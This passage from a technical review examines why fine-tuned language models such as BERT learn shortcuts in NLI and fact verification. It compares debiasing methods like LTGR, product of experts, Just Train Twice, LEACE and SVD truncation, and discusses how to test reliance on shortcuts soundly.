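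They checked this assumption with a planted shortcut. They added a digit to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses and varied how often it indicated the correct label, from 60% to 90%. They fine-tuned BERT on the whole dataset and tested it during training. Within the first 10,000 steps, accuracy rose to 100% on test examples with the correct digit and fell to almost 0% on those with a wrong one. This is clearer evidence about learning order than Du and colleagues' experiment of training on high-scoring examples first, because only the digit differed between the two test sets. But like the result with the planted quotation mark, this result is consistent with all three explanations.

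A model's early mistakes can also serve as a score. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) briefly trained a first model and flagged every training example it got wrong, assuming that many of these would be counterexamples to a shortcut. The most difficult group in MNLI consists of neutral pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. These pairs make up 1.0% of the training data, and the method flagged 67.1% of them. The reported rates imply that it flagged only about 6% of the contradictions with a negation word, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. A model therefore seems to depend heavily on negation early in training.

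However, this score is imprecise for finding particular counterexamples. The same rates imply that the first model got about 30% of the training set wrong, and only 2.2% of the flagged examples belonged to the most difficult group. Some of the others may be counterexamples to different shortcuts, and some may have doubtful labels. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the loss on SNLI and MNLI examples that 100 people had labelled, and found that disagreement among the annotators predicts how the loss develops.

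Some theory supports such early scores. Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that a network's early outputs can separate examples that have a shortcut feature from the rest. Their proof relies on simplicity bias rather than word statistics. However, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, consider loss an unreliable guide to which examples have shortcuts, because these examples are usually labelled correctly and lower the loss efficiently, as good examples do.

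Cao and colleagues instead check whether learning from an example would also help on held-out data without the shortcut, by measuring the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the gradient on that data. They also measure the share of the example's gradient that comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. This method is more closely tied to generalisation than the others, but it requires a set of examples known to be free of the shortcut. They tested it on a model with only 3.2 million parameters and on artificial tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10, where the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5.

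### A teacher with less confidence

Du and colleagues use their score in a training method called LTGR, for "Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer". It is a form of self-distillation, in which one model learns from the output probabilities of another model with the same architecture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model as usual. This is the teacher.
2. Compute the shortcut degree b of every training example.
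3. Soften the teacher's probabilities for each example according to b.
4. Train a new model, the student, on a mix of the softened probabilities and the true labels, then discard the teacher.

To soften the probabilities, the method raises each one to the power 1 − b and divides by the total so that they add up to one again:

s_j = p_j^(1−b) / Σ_k p_k^(1−b)

Utama and colleagues had used the same formula in *Mind the Trade-off*, with the bias-only model's confidence in place of b.

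Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and b is 0.5. The new powers are the square roots, 0.949, 0.265 and 0.173. Dividing each by their sum, 1.387, gives about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. If b is 0, nothing changes. If b is 1, every power is 1, so each label gets a third. The labels keep their order for any b below 1, which Du and colleagues give as one reason why the method does not harm ordinary accuracy.

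How much the probabilities change also depends on the teacher's confidence. The table shows the top label's softened probability for the teacher above and for a much more confident teacher that splits the remaining probability equally between the other two labels.

| Shortcut degree | Teacher's top probability 0.90 | Teacher's top probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
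| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After six epochs of training, a model is likely to be very confident about most of its training examples. For those examples, a shortcut degree of 0.5, the highest possible without a head match, hardly softens the target. In practice, LTGR should therefore strongly soften the targets only of examples with both a head match and stable word importances.

The student's loss combines two cross-entropies, with a weight of 0.8 on the softened probabilities s and 0.2 on the true label y:

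L = 0.2 · H(y, q) + 0.8 · H(s, q)

Here q is the student's probabilities. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so this is the same as training on the single target 0.2y + 0.8s. If the teacher's top label is correct, the example with b = 0.5 has a target of about 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. With b = 1 the target is 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27, so the correct label stays clearly ahead even with maximal softening. Du and colleagues also tried a weight of 0.9 and found that such strong regularisation can reduce accuracy.

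Softer targets could plausibly reduce gradient starvation. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so the weight on a shortcut can keep growing. With a target of 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27, the loss is lowest when the correct label's score is 0.56 above the others, and a larger gap raises the loss. The shortcut is then less likely to keep the model from learning other features.

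However, the student can match these targets while still using the shortcut. If most examples with "never" have softened targets, the student can learn to answer "contradiction" with low confidence whenever it sees the word.

### Results for BERT

The table compares LTGR with ordinary fine-tuning and three other methods that use a bias-only model. Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right with high confidence. Product of experts trains the main model together with the bias-only model. The third method presents examples in a fixed order, starting with those on which the bias-only model is most confident. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

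| Method | MNLI | Hard subset | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 | 85.10 | 54.01 | 62.40 |
| Reweighting | 83.54 | 76.83 | 57.30 | 84.32 | 56.37 | 64.89 |
| Product of experts | 82.19 | 77.08 | 58.57 | 82.35 | 58.09 | 64.27 |
| Fixed order | 81.03 | 76.97 | 56.39 | 81.20 | 55.36 | 64.29 |
| LTGR | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 | 85.46 | 57.88 | 65.03 |

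LTGR's main advantage is that it doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary data. On the OOD tests, it does about as well as product of experts. Product of experts scores slightly higher on HANS and Symmetric v1 but loses two to three points on ordinary data. With DistilBERT, LTGR's gains were mostly smaller, at 0.7 points on the hard subset, 2.1 on HANS and 1.5 on Symmetric v1.

Du and colleagues do not report how much their three runs varied. In Ravuru and Srivastava's three runs on HANS, the standard deviation was 1.65 points for ordinary BERT and 4.08 for BERT with product of experts. If Du and colleagues' runs varied by similar amounts, LTGR's gain of 5.9 points on HANS would be roughly two to four times its standard error. The gain is probably real, but the half-point difference from product of experts is too small to mean much. On Symmetric v1, which has 712 pairs, LTGR's gain is about 28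 pairs, and it trails product of experts by one or two.

The uncorrected baseline was also unusually low. Uncorrected BERT scored 61.1% on HANS in *Mind the Trade-off* and 62.4% in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, both higher than the 58.0% it reached here with LTGR. On Symmetric v1, it scored 57.9% in *Mind the Trade-off*, the same as with LTGR here. Du and colleagues suspect that their LSTM classification head made the model depend more on shortcuts. They retrained the other methods with the same head, so the comparison within the table is fair. But part of LTGR's gain may come from reducing a dependence on shortcuts that a standard head would not have added.

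Du and colleagues also tested LTGR on the planted quotation mark, which had made DistilBERT label every test pair as entailment. After LTGR, the model correctly labeled 98.63% of the entailments, 30.45% of the contradictions and 17.53% of the neutral pairs, the last two up from 0%. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was almost unchanged, at 82.10%.

The mark thus lost some of its influence, but the model still misclassified about 70% of the contradictions and 82% of the neutral pairs. This is a favourable case for the method, because the mark has a higher LMI than any natural cue in the dataset. LTGR adds no examples in which a marked pair has another label. Even the softest possible target for a marked training pair has entailment as the most likely label, so the student still learns the association in a weaker form.

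Du and colleagues offer further evidence that models trained with LTGR rely less on shortcuts by showing word importances for a single pair. The premise says that the lot where something is being built "had been vacant", and the hypothesis is "the lot had been vacant". The ordinary model gave weight only to words in the hypothesis, while the student trained with LTGR used both sentences. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the student still gives shortcut words a lot of weight on some other examples.

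### With the scores shuffled

To find out which parts of the method matter, Du and colleagues trained three more versions on MNLI. One used only the head match as its score, and another used only the stability. For the third, they shuffled the full scores among the training examples, which keeps the overall amount of softening about the same but breaks the link between an example and its score.

| Score | MNLI | Hard subset | HANS |
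|---|---|---|---|
| No softening (ordinary fine-tuning) | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| Head match only | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| Stability only | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| Both | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |
| Both, shuffled | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |

They conclude that the method depends on measuring the shortcut degree precisely. Results on the hard subset support this, since accuracy rose by 1.7 points with the real scores and fell by 1.7 points with shuffled ones. The HANS results support it less well, because accuracy still rose by 3.1 points with shuffled scores, which is 53% of the gain from the full method. About half of LTGR's largest improvement therefore did not require knowing which examples had high shortcut degrees.

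In *Mind the Trade-off*, self-distillation without a score similarly raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4%, about 40% of the way to the 69.1% that the full method reached with a bias-only model for word overlap. Learning from another model's probabilities, softened or not, seems to help on HANS by itself. This may be because such targets limit the student's confidence on all examples, which leaves more gradient for features it has not yet learned. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large outputs had a comparable effect on images, also without identifying the examples with shortcuts.

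The two tests may differ because they target different shortcuts. The hard subset tests for reliance on cue words in the hypothesis, which LMI is designed to identify. Softening examples according to their shortcut scores should help on this subset, while softening at random also weakens the counterexamples. HANS tests for reliance on word overlap, which the score doesn't measure directly, so general softening may account for much of the gain. If so, the ablation supports word statistics as an explanation for cue-word shortcuts but provides little evidence about overlap.

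It is also doubtful whether the score needs both parts. On HANS, the head match alone gave 84% of the full gain, and stability alone gave 72%. Du and colleagues take the combined score's advantage as evidence that the two measures are complementary, but on HANS it beats the head match alone by less than a point, which could be due to chance. It would have been useful to compare a version that softened every example's target by the same amount, to show how much the student gains from softer targets without per-example scores.

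A later method, which Mengnan Du helped develop, drops both parts. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023) computes the shortcut degree only from the teacher's confidence. When that confidence exceeds 0.9, Zirui He, Deng and colleagues move part of the correct label's weight to an extra dummy label, which they ignore in testing. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell from 84.5% to 81.2%. On FEVER, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.5% on ordinary examples and from 55.1% to 60.3% on Symmetric v1.

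Confidence is a crude sign of a shortcut. In He and colleagues' experiments on FEVER, the converging teacher was more than 90% confident on over 90% of ordinary examples and on about 80% of examples in the out-of-distribution tests.

He and colleagues also varied when they softened the labels. On Symmetric v1, the student scored 57.7% with softened labels throughout, 57.8% with ordinary labels in the last two epochs, and 60.3% with ordinary labels in the first two. The differences are small for a test of this size, but it is surprising that the student did best when softening started later. If models pick up shortcuts in the first epochs and then keep them, softening should matter most in those epochs.

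## Other methods, and whether better out-of-distribution accuracy means less reliance on shortcuts

LTGR discourages confident answers on examples where the model could use a shortcut. Other methods give such examples less weight during training or edit the finished model. Each method is based on an assumption about why models learn shortcuts, so its results can help evaluate the three explanations, but only if accuracy on an OOD test measures reliance on shortcuts. That accuracy can rise while reliance stays the same.

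### A second model that takes the shortcut

Reweighting multiplies the main model's loss on each example by 1 − b, where b is the probability a bias-only model assigns to the correct label. An example that the shortcut solves with 90% confidence therefore gets a weight of 0.1. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) squares this weight in a variant called debiased focal loss, which lowers it to 0.01.

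Reweighting is based on the assumption that word statistics are the problem, and that a model will stop using a cue once the cue no longer correlates with the label. With three labels, the weights don't fully remove the correlation. Suppose 90% of hypotheses with "never" are contradictions, 5% have the second label and 5% have the third, and the bias-only model has learned these rates exactly. After reweighting, contradictions still carry 49% of the total weight among these hypotheses, whereas an even split would give them 33%.

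Product of experts combines the two models during training. It multiplies their probabilities label by label, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and applies the cross-entropy loss to the combination:

c_k = b_k · m_k / Σ_j b_j · m_j

Here b_k and m_k are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to label k. This loss trains only the main model, which is used alone at test time. The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label has size 1 − c, where c is the combined probability of that label. In ordinary training, the size is 1 − m, where m is the main model's probability for that label.

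Suppose the hypothesis contains "never", and the bias-only model assigns a probability of 0.90 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. The table shows the push for a main model that is still guessing, and for one that has learned the shortcut and gives the same probabilities as the bias-only model.

| Correct label | Main model | Push in ordinary training | Push in product of experts |
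|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Guessing | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | Guessing | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Contradiction | Has learned the shortcut | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Neutral | Has learned the shortcut | 0.95 | 0.997 |

In the first row, the combination is already 90% right, so the main model has little to learn from the example. He, Zha and Wang (2019) show in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* that the gradient vanishes if the bias-only model is perfectly right, and equals the ordinary gradient if the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

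Product of experts should work whether a model favors the shortcut for its statistics or its simplicity, because the main model cannot lower its loss by learning a shortcut that the bias-only model has already learned. But it does not undo gradient starvation. In the earlier calculation with two labels and 10% counterexamples, the push on the task-relevant feature fell to 36% of its initial value once the network had learned the shortcut. With a bias-only model that has learned the same shortcut, the push on the shortcut is zero from the first step, but the push on the task-relevant feature starts at that same 36%. This is consistent with the slow convergence of He, Zha and Wang's models. They trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four.

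Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the example. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* tested what happens when this fails by adding a token to MNLI hypotheses that named one of the labels. In one version, the token was correct 80% of the time. In another, it was correct only 3% of the time, so it almost ruled out the label it named. In a third, a second token indicated whether the first was reliable, but the bias-only model was not given the second token. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network on test data where the tokens were random.

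| Method | Token names the label | Token rules out a label | Second token shows reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Product with a learned trust level | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Training with random tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting did little when the token ruled out a label, because the bias-only model then gave most correct labels a probability of about 50%, so all the examples got similar weights. Product of experts had trouble when the second token showed that the first was unreliable, because the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model's contribution. In testing, it gave the label named by the first token an average probability of only 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given it 33%, so it still relied on the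 shortcut, but in the opposite direction. The last method avoids this problem by learning how much to rely on the bias-only model for each example.

The ranking was different for BERT on HANS. Reweighting raised accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, while product of experts raised it to 67.9% and the version with learned trust to only 64.0%. On FEVER-Symmetric, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% with product of experts, without losing accuracy on ordinary examples. When Du and colleagues reran the method with their own classification head, accuracy rose by only four points.

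### Using a first model's mistakes

These methods need someone to identify the shortcut. Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, relies instead on the order in which models learn features. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second on a dataset that includes several copies of each example the first got wrong. This helps only if the first model has learned the shortcut and little else. The method therefore depends on models learning shortcuts first, as LaBonte and Muthukumar proved for the XOR model, but not on why they do.

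The length of the first stage matters, because a model that trains for too long also fits the counterexamples and makes few mistakes for the method to use. On the Waterbirds photos, where the background is the shortcut, the method worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs and got worse outside that range.

On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, reached 77.7% in the worst group. Only 2.2% of the first model's mistakes were neutral pairs with a negation word, so repeating the mistakes any number of times could not raise these pairs above 2.2% of the training data. With endless repetition, contradictions with a negation word, which support the shortcut, would fall to about a fifth of their original share. The method therefore weakens the shortcut more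 by reducing the share of examples that support it than by increasing the share of the hardest group.

On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, but Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels works about as well as group DRO, which reached 69.9%. A test on Waterbirds also suggests that label balance accounts for part of the benefit. Photos of waterbirds in front of water fit the shortcut, but they were common among the mistakes because few photos show waterbirds at all. Leaving them out of the repeated examples lowered worst-group accuracy by six percentage points.

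The method also needs more knowledge of the shortcut than its training procedure uses. Liu and colleagues chose its settings to maximize worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose settings to maximize average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

### Erasing a direction

If models rely on features that are easy to read, as the pretraining view proposes, then making a shortcut unreadable through feature erasure should stop them from using it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues developed the best-known erasure method in *LEACE* (2023). They argue that a model can use a feature only if its internal vectors carry information about it, and their method removes the information that a linear classifier could read.

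They prove that no linear classifier can beat guessing from base rates if, and only if, the average vector is the same for examples with the feature and examples without it. One direction of the proof is easy to follow. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector, so equal averages give it nothing to separate the groups by. LEACE makes the smallest change to the vectors that equalises the averages:

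1. Rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. Remove the part that lies along the direction correlated with the feature.
3. Undo the rescaling.

For a feature that is either present or absent, this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, so the model may still be able to detect the feature. For example, if one number in the vector is always 0 when the feature is present, and −1 or +1 equally often when it is absent, the averages are equal, but a network with a hidden layer can easily tell the two cases apart.

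Erasure can also remove too much, because the shortcut correlates with the label. Suppose each vector contains two numbers, y for the label and s for the shortcut, both +1 or −1, and they agree in 90% of examples. Erasing the shortcut with LEACE replaces them with y − 0.8s and 0. The sign of the first number still gives the label, but its size is only 0.2 in the 90% of examples where y and s agree, so a little noise in the vectors would cause errors there. A variant called SPLINCE is designed to avoid this by preserving the covariance between the vectors and the label.

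Ravuru and Srivastava found that erasing the cues BERT relied on lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. RoBERTa lost only two points on SNLI, perhaps because it relied on six cues rather than BERT's nine.

### Opposite rankings on two tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods using the cues from their automated search. One was a weighted product of experts, which gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. Another, SCER, discourages the model from using the direction in its vectors that corresponds to the shortcut, and tries to reduce errors in the group where the model does worst. The table gives BERT's averages over three runs.

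| Method | HANS accuracy | CivilComments worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| SCER | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| Refitted output layer | no gain | 71.8% |

The four methods' ranking on one test is the reverse of their ranking on the other. The weighted product of experts gained 12.6 points on HANS, more than four times the standard error, but its lead over the unweighted version was well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS, so it had less room to improve, and the weighted version raised its accuracy by 4.1 points.

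The reversal makes sense if the two tests measure different problems. To do well on HANS, BERT has to learn to compare sentences in a way that ordinary fine-tuning hardly teaches. In CivilComments, accuracy on the worst groups is low mainly because toxic comments are rare, and refitting the output layer can correct for this.

Worst-group accuracy can be lower for a model that relies less on a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava trained one product of experts on CivilComments with ten single-word cues, all of them insults, and another with the cues from their search, which include identity terms. The first reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% and the second 66.0%. But for all eight identities, the second model was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones. They conclude that it had suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly.

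### Dropping most of the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, proposed a method in June 2026 that needs no retraining and no bias-only model. It works on the update ΔW, the difference between a weight matrix after fine-tuning and before it. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Each piece takes the input's component along v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and adds that multiple of u_i to the output. The method keeps only the pieces of the update with the largest singular values and adds them back to the original weights.

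They tested three instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and a dataset of Quora question pairs. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured the accuracy gap between examples where the shortcut holds and examples where it fails. Dropping the smaller pieces narrowed the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

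The abstract gives the best result as "up to 5×", which does not match these figures. A 68% reduction makes the gap about three times smaller, and a fivefold reduction would require 80%. The percentages are also somewhat optimistic because, for each combination, Sun and Troitskii report the cutoff that narrowed the gap most within the accuracy limit. Choosing that cutoff requires test examples sorted by shortcut, although applying the method does not.

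The "tail" in the paper's title refers to the small singular values of the weight change, not to Du and colleagues' long tail of words with low LMI.

The discarded tail is also large. The best cutoffs kept only 5% to 20% of the pieces, and the singular values are spread so evenly that capturing 90% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared singular values) takes about three quarters of the pieces. The method may therefore work partly by moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, as Sun and Troitskii acknowledge. The size of the pieces does matter, at least on CivilComments, where keeping random pieces or the smallest ones gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap than keeping the largest.

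Finding shortcuts in the small directions of the update would be hard to reconcile with the simplest account of why models learn them first. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, which starts from random weights, the shortcut weights grow first and become larger than all the others, so the shortcut would lie in the largest directions. But a pretrained model may already represent "not" so clearly that a small change is enough to connect it with a label, after which the gradient fades. Learning to compare two sentences could take larger changes spread over more of the training. The model could then learn shortcuts first even though they account for little of the final update, which would fit the pretraining view.

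Sun and Troitskii tested only finished models, so their results cannot confirm this. Applying the same truncation to copies saved during training would show which directions appear first.

Their experiment with a planted cue shows that shortcuts are not always in the small directions. They put a marker in front of every negative film review in the training data and none of the positive ones. On a test where the marker was unrelated to sentiment, the model scored about 51%, down from about 88% before fine-tuning. As they dropped more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank, until the model was nearly back to its original state. They explain this by saying the marker was the only thing to learn. But the reviews also expressed sentiment, which the original model could already recognise, so fine-tuning replaced a good feature with an even easier one.

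### Higher accuracy without lower reliance

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) examined whether methods that improve out-of-distribution accuracy also reduce reliance on shortcuts. It used SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a given passage. It considered seven shortcut features, such as whether the answer is close to words from the question, appears early in the passage, or is short.

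For each feature, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those where the shortcut helps and those where it does not, and compared the model's accuracy on the two groups. They repeated this on 100 random samples of 800 questions per group and counted only the distance between the two groups' confidence intervals as the gap. They also calculated this gap for human annotators, because one group may be harder than the other. The difference in difficulty mattered mainly for answer length.

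They then applied three methods to BERT, one shortcut at a time. The first repeats examples from the rarer group until both groups are the same size. The second is the product of experts with a learned trust level. The third is confidence regularisation, the method from *Mind the Trade-off* whose formula LTGR uses to soften its targets. The table shows the average change in F1 on three other datasets, calculated from their results for six of the shortcuts. F1 measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers.

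| Method | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the rarer group | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Product with a learned trust level | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

Confidence regularisation was the only method that improved average OOD performance, but it did not always reduce reliance on shortcuts. When it targeted answers close to the question's words, F1 rose by 2.8 points on average across the three datasets, but the measured gap grew by 1.1 points. When it targeted words shared by the question and the passage, F1 rose by 1.5 points and the gap by 0.9. The product with a learned trust level reduced the gaps most on average but had the worst OOD results.

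Mikula and colleagues suspected that the other datasets share SQuAD's shortcuts, so they trained RoBERTa-large on each one and measured its gaps on SQuAD. Every gap that SQuAD training produced also appeared after training on at least one other dataset, and training on TriviaQA made all of them larger. The exception was AdversarialQA, whose questions were written to defeat a model. Training on it lowered reliance on every shortcut whose gap exceeded the human level. Confidence regularisation brought no improvement on this dataset.

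These results show that OOD accuracy and the gap can change independently. They are weaker evidence that reliance increased, because the increases were only about one point, and the gap compares different questions rather than the same question with and without the cue. A method could also shrink the gap just by lowering the model's accuracy on the easier group.

### Shortcuts that become easier to read

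In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER with several versions of debiased focal loss, product of experts and confidence regularisation. They then trained linear probes to detect the shortcut feature in each model's vectors, and used Voita and Titov's description length method to measure how easily the feature could be extracted. Their score, compression, is the uncompressed size of the probe's labels in bits divided by their compressed size, so a higher score means the feature is easier to extract.

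The table shows some of their results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column gives accuracy on HANS pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words but is not entailed by it.

| Model | Compression | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Product of experts with overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
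| Debiased focal loss with a very small BERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |

The probe had 18,542 training pairs, so a compression of 3.2 means about 5,800 bits and one of 4.8 means about 3,900. On MNLI, every method made overlap easier to extract but made predictions less dependent on it, at least by the HANS scores. A stronger setting of debiased focal loss also made overlap easier to extract. The effect was less consistent on SNLI, where two methods made overlap slightly harder to extract, and on FEVER, where the compression for negation words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31.

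Mendelson and Belinkov also compared the methods and found that shortcuts were usually easier to extract from more robust models. Six of the seven correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and the seventh, for negation on MNLI, was −0.26. Each was based on only six to eight models, so none would be statistically significant at the 5% level by itself.

However, a model can represent a feature without using it to choose the label. Mendelson and Belinkov accept this possibility, since some of their models had more extractable negation but were no more accurate on MNLI's hard subset. A model may even need to represent a shortcut to avoid the errors it causes. It has to detect that two sentences share their words before it can treat such pairs differently, and the network that learned to cancel out the planted token had to detect the token first.

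This limits how much pretraining can explain, because if extractability alone decided which features a model uses, the methods that made overlap more extractable should have increased reliance on it. However, Lovering and colleagues measured how easily models learn features in fine-tuning, not how easily a probe can read them afterwards. Extractability at the start could still determine what a model learns first, and the training loss could determine how the finished model uses it.

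### What a sound test needs

Researchers can test whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue by changing only that cue. For a cue that helps determine the label, such as "not", they should also keep the cue and change the rest of the example, as Joshi and colleagues recommend. Both tests should include examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one. Mendelson and Belinkov report HANS accuracy only for pairs that are not entailments, and a model could improve on those just by answering "entailment" less often.

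An OOD test is informative only if the shortcut does not predict the label in the test set. Researchers can check this by running a bias-only model on the test set to see whether it beats chance. FEVER-Symmetric is designed so that a model that reads only the claims cannot beat chance. Researchers should also measure other shortcuts, because reducing reliance on one can increase reliance on another. In experiments by Mikula and colleagues, the gaps for shortcuts that a method did not target grew by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average.

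Even when a method really reduces reliance on a shortcut, its proposed mechanism may not be the cause. LTGR kept about half of its gain on HANS when Du and colleagues shuffled its scores. The same control would work for reweighting and product of experts, with the bias-only model's outputs shuffled among the examples. Researchers also need to choose settings without looking at the OOD test; *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* used that test to choose settings for one of its methods. They also need to compare models of similar accuracy, because a less accurate model may respond less to every feature.
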